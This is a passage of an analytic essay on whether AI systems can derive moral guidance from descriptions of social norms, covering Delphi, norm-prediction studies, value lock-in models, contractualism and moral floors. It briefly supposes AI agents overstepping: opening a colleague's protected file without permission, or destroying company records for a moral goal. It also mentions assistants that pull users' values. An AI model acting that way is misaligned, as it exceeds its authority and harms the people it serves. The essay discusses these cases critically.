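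The change of wording matters because "have the right" is ambiguous. It can mean that the law and other people respect the right, or that everyone is entitled to it regardless. In the first sense, disagreement might sometimes accurately describe an unfair world. The developers suggest much the same explanation, but they still counted the disagreements as errors because they assumed that everyone should have every right in the Declaration. They state this assumption openly, and point out that the Declaration's ban on slavery excludes the views of people who support slavery.

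Delphi's developers then trained an improved version, Delphi+, on another 78,131 queries from the public, many of them about gender, race and other social identities. Crowdworkers supplied the corrections, so the answers still came from recorded judgements. But the developers chose the questions with equality in mind, and the rate of disagreement about rights fell from 1.3% to 0.68%. This was a good decision, and it meant using a moral standard to choose which descriptive data to collect.

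### Does predicting a judgement amount to making one?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that Delphi isn't descriptive. They accept that a representative collection of judgements could help researchers measure what a population thinks. But a system that outputs moral judgements ranks possible states of the world as better or worse, and in their view this is normative "regardless of context". An earlier version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), points out that Delphi's developers list "Judge" as the last of four stages for a machine ethics system.

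In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries for their moral views since 1981. The social scientists who run it publish the most common answers without endorsing them. Claiming that everyone should follow the most common opinion would take further arguments, which Jiang and colleagues say they don't offer.

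The reply is right as a point of logic, and "regardless of context" is too strong. Raz's dinner guest can tell a vegetarian friend "You shouldn't eat this dish" without claiming that eating meat is wrong. A machine's output could be detached in the same way.

The World Values Survey shows how many people gave each answer, in which country and in which year, whereas Delphi only outputs a verdict such as "It's wrong". A reader can't tell whether this predicts a near-unanimous view or a narrow majority, or who the people were. They were mostly white Americans, as far as Talat and colleagues could establish from the datasets that recorded this. A sentence like "Most of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this wrong" would be more accurate.

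Without this information, we also can't tell what sort of judgement an answer expresses. Delphi said "you shouldn't" drink coffee if you're Mormon, and gave the same answer for if you're pregnant. The first presumably reflects a religious rule and the second a view about health. Someone who isn't Mormon could report the religious rule without accepting it, but Delphi's output doesn't show that it is a report.

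How people use the output matters even more than how it is worded. In one experiment, the developers used Delphi to improve a program that writes short stories. The program proposed five options for the next sentence, Delphi scored how acceptable each version of the story was, and the program generally kept the one with the best score. Human readers rated the resulting stories higher for qualities such as care and fairness. Delphi's score determines how the story continues without anyone reading it as a report of what people think. The forecasting tool's 0.8 likewise determined what happened next once the company connected it to the calendar.

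This does no harm in a story about a boy who plays handball. The developers also say that Delphi should not serve as a moral authority, and that humans should decide whether and how to use its output in automated decisions. That is good advice, but the people deciding will need the additional arguments that the developers don't offer.

### Averages and oxen

One such argument is that a crowd can be wiser than its members. Talat and colleagues recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close. They think it is a mistake to treat morality the same way, because an ox has a weight that anyone can check. Jiang and colleagues use the similar example of guessing the number of marbles in a jar to explain how someone who believes in objective moral truth might defend their method. They don't say whether they hold that belief themselves.

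The argument has a problem whether or not there are moral truths. An average is accurate when individual errors go in different directions and cancel out. If everyone had looked at the ox through the same distorting lens, a million more guesses wouldn't have helped. Shared prejudice has the same effect on moral judgements. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe. A larger survey there would only measure the prejudice more precisely.

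Jiang and colleagues accept this. They take their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that we could find moral principles by looking for patterns in people's judgements. In 1971 Rawls added that we should revise theory and judgements in light of each other, a process he called reflective equilibrium. Even the 1951 method was more selective than Delphi, because it used only considered judgements from people who were reasonably well informed, sympathetic and impartial. A standard for whose judgements count is itself partly normative, and a collection of Reddit posts doesn't provide one.

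Talat and colleagues also object to Jiang and colleagues' pride in the diversity of their data. We should expect a description of a population to include conflicting judgements, but a moral theory that included them all would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers always start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistency. This justifies including conflicting judgements in the data better than it justifies how Delphi handles them. A philosopher who finds two intuitions in conflict looks for a reason to give one of them up. Training adjusts Delphi towards whichever answer is more frequent in the data, and its developers admit that it doesn't resolve conflicts in the way philosophers recommend.

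Finally, Talat and colleagues worry about accountability. Suppose an assistant built on Delphi gives the notes to Priya. If she complains to the crowdworkers, they can say they were only asked about blenders and phone calls. The developers can say they only describe opinion. Talat and colleagues conclude that nobody in particular holds the view the machine expresses, so nobody has to defend it. But the company that decided to let the predictions assign the work does have to defend it. The risk is that the predictions make the company's decision easy to overlook, and a more accurate system would make it even easier to overlook.

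### Machines that beat every participant

AI systems have become much better at predicting human judgements since Delphi. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 estimate the average rating for each scenario.

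GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings. Strimling and colleagues also found that its estimates were closer to the group's average than those of any of the 555 participants. The model could use decimals, but it still beat 553 participants after the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures probably understate what is possible now. Harder tests have also appeared, such as the 2026 benchmark of arbitrary norms.

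GPT-4.5 still made some large mistakes:

| Scenario | GPT-4.5's estimate | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 3.02 | 7.72 |
| Reading in church | 2.73 | 6.43 |
| Running at a football game | 7.77 | 4.55 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 7.85 | 5.39 |

Perhaps the participants were thinking of hymn books when they rated reading in church. The models from different companies tended to make the same mistakes, so a developer can't rely on one model to catch another's errors.

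The comparison with people is a little unfair, because the models estimated an average, while the participants said how appropriate they themselves found each behaviour. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such a rating is more an estimate of a shared cultural standard than a personal preference.

That is plausible for belching at a family dinner, but less so when a participant thinks the norm is silly or unjust. A participant might rate crying on a bus highly because they believe people ought to be kinder about it, while knowing that most others would rate it lower. By this measure, that participant is inaccurate. The theory of appropriateness had the same problem with dissenters' moral claims.

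The argument also implies that the average rating can misrepresent what people think. If each rating is a guess about what others think, people can share a mistaken guess, as the husbands in Riyadh did. A model could then predict the ratings perfectly and still be wrong about what people privately approve of.

An average can also hide disagreement. If half the participants rated a behaviour 0 and the other half 9, the average would be 4.5, about the same as if everyone had rated it near the middle of the scale. An AI given only the average couldn't distinguish a behaviour that nobody much minds from one that half the population finds outrageous.

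### What a correct prediction leaves open

Suppose engineers fix all of this, and the meeting assistant can predict exactly what each colleague would say about any way of assigning the notes, now or next year. The company still has to decide how much weight to give their answers, and that depends partly on why they answer as they do.

Spizzirri notes that, besides conviction, whim or conformity, a recorded choice could reflect a misunderstanding of the options or an attempt to influence what the AI does later. Such attempts become more likely as people learn that a system is recording their choices. If Tom knows that the assistant learns from ratings, he has a reason to rate the old custom as entirely appropriate. The assistant could predict his ratings perfectly without determining whether he believes them.

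Engineers can try to infer people's motives through what researchers call an assistance game. The machine assumes that a human has a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, and treats the human's choices as evidence about the scores. Spizzirri objects that this only moves the is-ought gap. The objection rests on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there is no correct set of scores to find.

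The objection does not apply when a utility function is used only for prediction. An economist can assume one to forecast what shoppers will buy without making any claim about what they ought to have. The assumption becomes normative when a machine is built to maximise that function.

A more careful machine could avoid a single score by listing every option that no other option beats on all the relevant values at once. In the office, a rota might be the fairest way to assign note-taking, and always choosing the fastest typist might produce the best notes, so both would be on the list. But Spizzirri points out that the machine eventually has to act, and the list doesn't determine which option it should take.

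Spizzirri's third worry is that an AI can change what our moral words mean in practice. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to get users' consent before it does anything important, where consent means explicit approval. Over the years, the assistant becomes a trusted companion, and users approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets explicit approval every time, but nobody who collected the training data considered whether approval given in these circumstances is still the kind of consent that matters.

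Even so, Spizzirri thinks some attempts to specify values might succeed. On this account, a specification becomes a trap when it stops changing in response to the people it governs, so an AI that kept learning might avoid the trap. Leibo and colleagues recommend something similar, which they call continual adaptation. This is a natural response to changing norms, but it may not be enough if the AI also influences the people it is learning from.

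### Learning from the people you influence

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies this possibility with a mathematical model. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Osindero also co-wrote the appropriateness papers. In the model, every person has a personal AI assistant that learns their values from how they behave. Because the person relies on the assistant, it also pulls them towards the values it has learned. These are always slightly out of date, so the assistant pulls the person back towards values they used to hold.

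The model represents values as positions in a space. For simplicity, we can use a single line. Let $V$ be the user's current values, $M$ the assistant's picture of them, and $E$ the values that would suit the user's social environment best. In the full model, four things change a user's values: random exploration, the influence of friends, the assistant's pull, and learning from the environment. If all users are identical and there is no randomness, friends have no effect, because they already agree. That leaves two equations, in which a dot means "rate of change":

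$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V)$$

$$\dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $w$ is how fast the user learns from the environment, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant learns about the user.

Now suppose the environment moves at a steady speed $v$. After a while, the user and the assistant move at that speed too, each some distance behind. For the assistant to keep up, $\lambda(V - M)$ must equal $v$, so the assistant's picture trails the user by $v/\lambda$. The assistant therefore pulls the user backwards with a force of $\alpha v/\lambda$. For the user to keep moving at speed $v$ in spite of this, the first equation requires

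$$v = -\frac{\alpha v}{\lambda} + w(E - V)$$

and rearranging gives the user's lag behind the environment:

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Tomašev and colleagues write the size of the lag in the equivalent form $v(\alpha + \lambda)/(\lambda w)$. Without an assistant, $\alpha$ is zero and the lag is $v/w$. Adding the assistant multiplies the lag by $1 + \alpha/\lambda$, a factor that depends on how hard the assistant pulls compared with how fast it learns.

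For example, let $v = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$:

| Assistant | Pull $\alpha$ | Learning rate $\lambda$ | User's lag behind environment | Assistant's lag behind user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.1 | – |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Slow learner, strong pull | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The lag is five times as large with the slow learner. A stronger pull increases the lag to 1.7 but leaves the last column at 0.2. This feature of the model is worrying because users can compare the assistant's picture of them with how they see themselves, and by that test the stronger assistant looks as good as the weaker one.

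These equations partly support Spizzirri. If the assistant stops learning altogether ($\lambda = 0$), the lag grows without limit. With the same pull of 0.2, the user's values move at only a third of the environment's speed. An assistant that keeps learning does much better. But in the model it still holds its user back whenever it has any pull, so keeping a specification open doesn't remove the problem.

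### What the simulations found

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people with assistants, this time including randomness and friends. They used 60 dimensions of value, 40 that applied to everyone and 20 that applied only to people's local communities. When the environment changed steadily, people with stronger assistants ended up further from its best values and had lower utility, which the researchers describe as something like happiness or success in coordinating with others.

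They then tried sudden shocks, like those a new technology or an ecological crisis might cause. The stronger the assistant's pull, the longer people took to get back to 90% of their earlier utility. Recovery times rose sharply when the pull was above about 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below about 0.1. After one extreme shock, people with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while people with a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted. These people kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants still agreed with them. The authors call this a trust trap, and they call the general problem value lock-in, meaning that people's values get stuck when circumstances have changed.

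"Trap" may overstate what happens after a single shock, since the paper proves in an appendix that the effects of any one shock eventually fade in the basic model. With the default settings for the other parameters, the effect takes roughly 20 steps to shrink to a bit over a third of its size when there is no assistant, about 46 with a pull of 0.1, and about 128 with a pull of 0.5. In real life, a new shock might arrive before such a slow recovery finished.

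In an extension of the model, the environment partly follows people's average values, as laws and institutions do. Everything in the model then slows down together. If institutions respond to people at a rate of 0.1 and the other values match our slow learner's, society changes at one sixth of the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, compared with one half if there were no assistants.

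Another extension concerns communities that need different values. Suppose one group does best at +1 on some scale and another at −1. If the groups influence each other as strongly as they learn from their own circumstances, they end up at about +⅓ and −⅓, which suits neither. In this extension, a developer who builds one fixed set of values into every assistant can have a similar effect, even if the two groups never meet. People who want a patchwork of communities therefore have some reason to worry both about AI that learns from each user, which may keep communities tied to their past values, and about AI that follows a central set of values, which may make communities more alike.

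The main qualitative result, that a stronger pull always makes people worse off in a changing environment, follows almost directly from the assumptions. In the basic model, an assistant can't tell people anything new about the world, and when it acts for them it uses values even older than their own, so it could hardly help. The formula for the lag is more informative, because it isn't obvious in advance that the pull and the learning rate would matter only through their ratio.

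The evidence that real assistants behave like this is also indirect. The paper cites experiments in which an opinionated writing assistant shifted people's views on policy, and in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, with effects that lasted at least two months. These experiments show that AI can change people's minds, but the AI was pushing people towards new views, and in the second case away from deeply held beliefs. In the model, the AI pulls people back towards views they already had. Flattering chatbots may well do this, but we would need to measure that effect separately.

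### The best values for what?

The model relies throughout on $E$, the position of the best values. The authors define it as the "optimal" set of normative values, the one expected to bring the most utility under current conditions. They also say they "do not make any prescriptive ethical claims", and that resisting some social processes may sometimes be morally necessary.

These statements are compatible if "optimal" only means "best for getting on in this society". But then a long lag isn't necessarily bad. Rosa Parks's values were far from the ones that would have brought her an easy life in Montgomery in 1955. In the model she would count as maladapted, with low utility, and a gradual move towards her neighbours' values would count as recovery.

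The same is true of a whole society that is changing for the worse. Suppose a government is dismantling human rights, and people who adapt to this do better than those who don't. Assistants that pulled everyone back towards their old values would slow the adaptation. The lag would still be 0.5 rather than 0.1, but here the larger lag would be a good thing. Tomašev and colleagues list this among the model's limitations, saying that the model can't distinguish harmful from helpful change and that a strong attachment to past values might sometimes protect people.

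They nevertheless conclude that alignment needs to adapt to a changing society, and that people should be free to develop their own views. The first conclusion needs the premise that the changes are, on the whole, ones that people ought to keep up with. The second is attractive, but it is a moral claim about freedom that no equation in the model supports.

This is a practical problem, and the authors discuss two remedies. One is for the assistant to learn faster, which only requires better information about the user, although they warn that very fast updates could make it unstable. The other is for the assistant to weaken its pull whenever the user's values are far from $E$. This works well in their simulations, where $E$ is known. Outside a simulation, the authors say, developers would have to use indirect signals to estimate the distance.

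One obvious signal is how smoothly people get on with those around them. In Priya's office, someone who came to believe in sharing the notes equally would get on less smoothly at first. An assistant that used this signal would weaken that person's new belief, making it easier for the office to talk them out of it. A company that wanted the opposite would have to tell the assistant that equal sharing was better.

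## Which added moral premises have been proposed, and what does each cost?

If a company tells its assistant that equal sharing is better, it has supplied a moral premise, but one too narrow to determine who gets the worst shifts or whether a manager's time counts for more than a trainee's. AI researchers and philosophers have proposed more general premises, and most of them, unlike the pragmatists, state theirs openly. All the proposals still need facts about norms, but they differ in what they use those facts for, and therefore in how much weight the office's custom should carry.

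### Standards that nobody could reasonably reject

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to the usual goal of aligning AI with whatever people prefer. Preferences change and conflict, and people sometimes acquire them from oppressive norms, so an AI would need a further standard to decide which ones to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards.

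They think developers already do something like this without realising it. Paid labellers who compare two chatbot answers usually judge which better meets a criterion such as truthfulness, not which they would enjoy reading more.

Meeting the standards of a role doesn't make behaviour right, since a getaway driver can meet the standards of that role too. The moral part of the proposal is the requirement that people agree on the standards. Following T. M. Scanlon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that developers should be able to justify an AI's standards to each person affected, on grounds that none of them could reasonably reject. Descriptions of norms still matter a lot, because they show what people expect of a meeting assistant, whom its choices affect and what those people complain about.

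Priya can object that the office custom gives her extra work because of her sex, and Tom can object that a rota would take an hour of his time now and then. Priya's objection is surely stronger, but a survey of the staff wouldn't show that. Leibo and colleagues treat an objection as reasonable when the community wouldn't punish it, and Priya's fails that test because the office would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues need a sense of "reasonable" in which she can be right even if everyone in the office responds coldly. They cite Rawls and Scanlon for this sense but don't work it out, so much of the moral premise is arguably still missing.

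They spend more time on the worry that people won't agree. They answer that an AI could follow norms people would agree to, even if nobody has negotiated them. They add that many AI systems barely affect outsiders, so people who disagree can each run their own. Where a system could seriously harm others, they hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. Separate systems wouldn't help in the office, because Priya and Tom attend the same meeting and somebody has to write the notes. The assistant would have to work out what they would both agree to.

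### Bargains that a machine could work out

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe how a machine might do this. They think of an agreement as something that self-interested people join freely because each expects to do better than under their best alternative. One way to define the ideal agreement is as the arrangement $x$ with the largest Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash:

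$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Here $\Delta u_i(x)$ is person $i$'s gain from arrangement $x$ compared with not cooperating. Multiplying the gains disfavours arrangements in which anyone gains almost nothing, because one tiny gain makes the whole product tiny.

Finding the ideal arrangement may take more computing than it is worth. The AI therefore chooses a method $m$ that leads to an arrangement $x_m$, and takes the method's cost $C$ into account:

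$$\max_{m} \; E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

An AI could find out what people would agree to by having them negotiate, or by simulating the negotiation, but applying an existing rule takes less effort. Levine and colleagues treat such rules as the stored results of earlier bargaining. Rules therefore serve as a first guess at what people would agree to, and the AI should look further when the stakes are high or the situation is unusual. For example, suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has accepted an invitation and is happy for it to go on late. A police officer who doesn't know this would reasonably enforce the ban. An AI that did know could make an exception, because the ban is meant to approximate an agreement and these people have actually agreed to the noise.

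(The formula has a technical problem. Measuring one person's utility in units half the size doubles every product, which doesn't affect which arrangement is best. But it does double the benefit relative to the cost, so it can change which method the AI chooses. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way of making their idea precise.)

They also tested whether prompts could get language models to reason in these ways. The main test had 120 easy cases, where following the rule and bargaining led to the same answer, and 120 hard ones, where everyone would benefit if the AI broke a common rule. In one kind of case, an AI agent has to decide whether to open a collaborator's protected file when the collaborator can't be reached. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both sets but produced the most text. Models that applied rules were quick but did badly on the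 hard cases. Models that first chose which method to use were mostly accurate and produced an amount of text between the other two.

The researchers used the ideal bargain to set the correct answers, so the test shows that models can follow instructions to reason like contractualists, but not that contractualists are right about the file. If an agent misjudges what its absent collaborator would accept, it will have opened someone's private file without permission.

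For the meeting assistant, the main difficulty is the phrase "without cooperating". Suppose that having notes is worth 6 to Priya and 6 to Tom, and that writing them costs the writer 4. If Priya writes them at a fraction $p$ of meetings, she gets $6 - 4p$ on average and Tom gets $2 + 4p$. The best bargain depends on what would happen if they failed to agree:

| If there is no agreement | Priya gets | Tom gets | Priya's share of the notes in the best bargain |
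|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody writes notes or gets the blame | 0 | 0 | Half |
| Nobody writes notes, and Priya gets cool looks costing her 2 | −2 | 0 | Three quarters |
| The custom continues | 2 | 6 | All |

In the second row, the product is $(8 - 4p)(2 + 4p)$, which is largest when $p$ is 0.75. Priya has more to lose if talks fail, so she does more of the work. In the third row, any sharing would make Tom worse off than he is now, so no change benefits both of them. The penalties that keep the custom going also weaken Priya's bargaining position, so the supposedly ideal bargain reproduces part or all of the custom.

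Levine and colleagues partly answer this by counting only agreements free of deception, manipulation and coercion. If cool looks are a kind of coercion, the second row doesn't apply. They also say that much of their account would still hold if mutual benefit were replaced with another standard, such as what nobody could reasonably reject. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a version centred on impartial deliberation, and an impartial person would presumably not give Priya extra work because her colleagues are unpleasant to her. These are improvements, but they make the result depend on a moral judgement about pressure or impartiality that the bargaining formula doesn't contain.

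The theory began as an account of how people actually think about morality. Levine presented it that way at a 2025 symposium, *I Know I Should*, where Leibo presented the theory of appropriateness. Levine's account starts with self-interested people who need each other's help. It may well describe how a large part of morality works, but as a premise about what AI ought to do, it offers little to anyone whose help the others don't need.

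### Does the interpretation do all the work?

Critics of norm-based proposals object that the norms themselves contribute very little. They argue that an AI that applied rules literally would follow their wording at the expense of their purpose. People follow rules well because they know what the rules are for and when an exception would do no harm. The critics say an AI that understood all this would have learned human values, so we might as well make those values the target.

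An example from Levine and colleagues helps the critics. If a road sign reads "emergency vehicles only", it might be fine for a doctor to drive past it in an ordinary car to reach a patient, and wrong for an ambulance driver to drive past it to visit a friend. The sign's wording doesn't settle these cases, and moral principles have the same problem. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a general principle rarely determines its own application, and cites findings that in a substantial portion of cases in the preference data developers use to train models, the principles conflicted or didn't favour either answer.

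Razeghi adds that a model's interpretations often appear only in the responses it generates once people are using it. An audit of other responses can therefore miss them. For example, an auditor might read the assistant's excellent answers to a hundred textbook questions about equal treatment without checking whose name is in the calendar.

The rules can still be useful even though, as the critics point out, someone has to interpret them. Suppose the company tells the assistant to share administrative tasks fairly. The assistant must decide whether answering the phone is an administrative task and whether part-timers should take as many turns as everyone else, but it doesn't need to know what Priya wants from life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly say that complying with a limited set of constraints takes less information than inferring everyone's preferences. Still, if the developers train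 the assistant to count part-timers' turns in proportion to their hours, they have added to the moral premise and should say so.

### Fair procedures and unequal claims

We might avoid some of these disputes by asking who should decide and how. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task is to find fair principles for AI that people with widely differing moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling develop this idea, arguing that AI should be aligned with principles that come out of fair processes. They also argue that slogans such as "be helpful, honest and harmless" don't adequately address the need to justify an AI's behaviour to the people it affects.

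The premise is that whoever runs an AI owes those people a justification, and that a fair process can provide one. The organisers can use facts about norms to decide whom to include and which justifications people might accept. If some of the staff are religious and others aren't, a justification from scripture won't be acceptable to all of them.

Suppose the company lets its eight staff vote on the custom, and the five men outvote the three women to keep it. The process was fair in the sense that everyone had one vote. But the only reason the company could give Priya is that five people would rather she did the work. A defender of fair process can reply that a vote isn't fair when a majority uses it to unload work on a minority. That seems right, but we noticed the problem by looking at the result, so we were already relying on a view about which results are fair.

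This makes the proposal less neutral than it first appears, but still more neutral than most. Someone who thinks women's objections count for less will reject both the process and its outcome. Nearly everyone else can accept the process, including people who disagree about religion and politics, because they all have experience of taking turns.

People's claims can also differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's approach, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. It also defends using randomness in algorithmic decisions. Suppose only Priya and Tom can take the notes today, and Priya has taken them at the last ten meetings. Her claim to be spared looks stronger than his, so the assistant could draw lots that give Tom a three-in-four chance of getting the job.

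A weighted lottery gives the weaker claim some weight, which always choosing the person with the weaker claim to take the notes does not. This advantage grows when thousands of offices use the same assistant, because giving the notes to the fastest typist in every office would burden the same sort of person everywhere. But Broome's principle doesn't tell us how to measure a claim, so someone has to decide that Priya's is three times as strong as Tom's, and whether a tight deadline or a sore wrist should change the odds.

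### Giving existing norms the benefit of the doubt

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gives established norms more authority than the contractualists do, but she doesn't treat them as final. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy depends on whether information flows as the norms of its context allow. If a doctor tells a patient's employer about an illness the patient disclosed in confidence, the doctor violates the norms of medicine, even if nobody ever thought of the information as secret.

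When a new technology breaches an established norm, Nissenbaum presumes that the norm should stand. Critics of the norm can overturn this presumption by showing that the new practice is better. She compares the two practices first on harms, freedom, fairness and the balance of power, and then on how well each serves the purposes of the context, such as curing patients in health care.

Extended from privacy to norms in general, the premise is that an AI ought to follow an established norm unless a moral review supports doing something else. Describing the norms comes first, and it is often enough to settle what the AI ought to do, since most norms will never need a review. The assistant's own training would probably need one, because staff who agreed to transcripts as a record of decisions may not expect the company to use them to predict who can't say no.

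The note-taking custom has an initial presumption in its favour, but it fails Nissenbaum's moral review because a rota would produce the notes just as well without giving the extra work to women. Leibo and colleagues also tie appropriate behaviour to context, but their design principles use "broader societal constraints" instead of a moral review.

A natural objection is that the presumption favours whoever the old norms favour. Until someone asks for a review, Priya keeps taking the notes, and asking for one may get her another cool look. A defender can reply that long-standing norms often contain unwritten knowledge, which newcomers, including machines, tend to underestimate. This is a good reason to be careful about changing how a hospital handles its records, but a weaker one when punishment alone could have kept a norm going. A company could reduce the problem by having the assistant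 start the review itself whenever one group does most of an unpopular job.

### Moral principles with facts to apply them

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, who used the is-ought gap to argue against machines that imitate people, want to start from ethical principles and use observation to apply them. One of these is a generalisation principle with roots in Kant. Roughly, I may act for certain reasons only if I can rationally believe that those reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. A shoplifter who steals a watch because it is easy fails this test, because if everyone with that reason did the same, shops would lock up their watches and stealing one would no longer be easy. The principle is normative, but whether shops would lock up their watches is a factual question that a machine could answer from data.

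Tom also seems to fail. He holds back because he wants to have the notes without writing them, and if everyone with that reason held back, there would be no notes. But suppose Tom's full reason is that he wants the notes, he is a man, and women will write them. If every man with that reason held back, the women would go on writing the notes and his reason would still hold. We could reply that being a man is no excuse, but that relies on a principle about which differences between people matter. Kim and colleagues also have a principle of respect for people's autonomy, which might help if the women are writing the notes only under pressure.

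*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) comes to the same idea from machine learning. A system that learns all its norms from data, as Delphi and the chatbot Tay did, holds correct moral beliefs only by luck. Olson wants to give such systems "moral guard rails", very abstract axioms such as the worth of a human being. The system should treat what people say as evidence about what they believe, and try to trace a norm back to an axiom before adopting it. It can then give different answers to "What does this population think should be done?" and "What do I think should be done?"

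Olson proposes a test adapted from research on children, who seem to distinguish moral rules from conventions at an early age. Researchers first train the system on correct judgements, then on a second set with the judgements reversed, such as that people should hit each other with bats. A system passes if it then reverses its judgements about conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, but still judges it wrong to hit people.

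The test would catch a system like Tay. But the researchers decide which judgements are moral and which answers are correct, so the test measures how firmly a system holds the beliefs they chose. A slaveholder could write their own version of the test and build a system that passed it. Olson anticipates a similar objection, that the axioms hold only because the people who encoded them say so, much as if God had commanded them. The reply is that very abstract axioms depend less on the outlook of any one society. Olson still takes the objection seriously and calls for work on a more autonomous kind of machine ethics.

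Abstract axioms are also harder to apply to cases like Priya's. The assistant can't derive "Women should take the notes" from the worth of a human being, so it will class the custom as a convention and might follow it as it follows the dress code. To reject the custom, the assistant has to see that it conflicts with Priya's worth as a person, and her colleagues would say they respect her enormously. An axiom against giving people extra work because of their sex would rule out the custom, but it is much less abstract, and many societies have rejected it.

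### A moral floor

Another approach is to hold every AI to a short list of universal rules and let communities decide the rest. Dönmez and Falenska (2026) recommend this in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, a review of 281 papers on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. When they sorted the papers by goal, the most common label was "underspecified". They suggest a "moral floor" based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, with constraints against such things as serious harm, deception and coercion. Local norms would sit above the floor, and each user's preferences above those.

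In this scheme, a descriptive theory covers everything above the floor, but the floor itself needs another source. Dönmez and Falenska say that social science can clarify how values, norms and moral judgements are defined and put into practice, but not which of them should govern an AI.

The floor does little to protect Priya, however. An extra hour of typing isn't serious harm, nobody has deceived her, and a cool look is coercion only if we stretch the word, so the assistant may follow a local norm that women take the notes. We could raise the floor by adding a rule against sex discrimination. That would be a good rule for the company's office, but fewer communities would then accept the floor as common morality. A provider of base models has the same choice when it decides which safeguards are fundamental.

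Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023), in *Appropriateness is all you need!*, set a higher floor for chatbots. They distinguish three kinds of appropriateness:

- Technical-discursive appropriateness means following the rules that make conversation possible, such as not contradicting oneself.
- Social appropriateness varies between cultures. Americans often ask "How are you?" as a greeting, while Germans usually ask it because they want to know.
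- Moral appropriateness is the same in every context. It includes duties to help as well as duties not to harm, so a chatbot shouldn't end the conversation when a user mentions a grandmother's recent death, even if that is the safest thing to do.

Separating social from moral appropriateness lets an AI adapt its manners while keeping its morals fixed. But the AI needs a way to distinguish the two, and the people around it may disagree about which norms are moral. Priya's colleagues probably see the note-taking custom as manners, while she sees it as unfair. If the developers ask the staff how to classify it, the staff's norms will determine what counts as a moral question.

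Kempt and colleagues also warn of "corporate mainstreaming". When crowdworkers train a chatbot by following a company's guidelines, it picks up the manners of corporate America, and people who talk to it every day may pick them up too. They want companies to publish these norms and open them to public debate. This would be useful even if a company's values were excellent. If a supplier programmed a rota into every copy of its meeting assistant, it would change how thousands of offices divide their work, and the people who work there should at least be able to find out why.

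### Using shared values to catch an AI's mistakes

An AI can make mistakes in moral reasoning, and norms might help to catch them. Anthropic takes this approach in the January 2026 version of the constitution for its Claude models. It tells Claude to keep a very strong default of acting in conventional ways and respecting values that most people share, such as opposition to murder and torture and support for fairness and keeping commitments. If Claude reaches a conclusion that seriously conflicts with these values, it should take the conflict as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing that reasoning seems. Claude may still discuss unusual moral conclusions, but should be very reluctant to act on them.

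Anthropic's bridge premise is roughly that an AI shouldn't act on moral conclusions that almost everyone would find abhorrent. Anthropic treats conflict with widely shared values as a reason for caution, but it doesn't define what is right as what most people accept. If there is a true universal ethics, it hopes that Claude will be good by that standard.

The alarm wouldn't go off if the meeting assistant introduced a rota for taking notes. A rota breaks with office custom, but hardly anyone anywhere thinks it's monstrous for a man to take notes. The alarm would go off if the assistant concluded that the only way to end sexism at work was to destroy the company's records.

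The obvious drawback is that the moral majority has sometimes been badly wrong. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, an AI built this way might have found John Woolman's arguments against it convincing and still kept drawing up contracts for the sale of slaves. In the rule's defence, such an AI could still have said that it agreed with Woolman. And if an AI instead acted on its own moral judgement, its mistakes would spread further than his, because every copy of the model may make the same mistake at once. How persuasive this is depends on how often we expect an AI's dissent to resemble Woolman's and how often a fanatic's. The case for the rule may weaken as AI systems become better at moral reasoning, though people would need some way of telling that they had improved.

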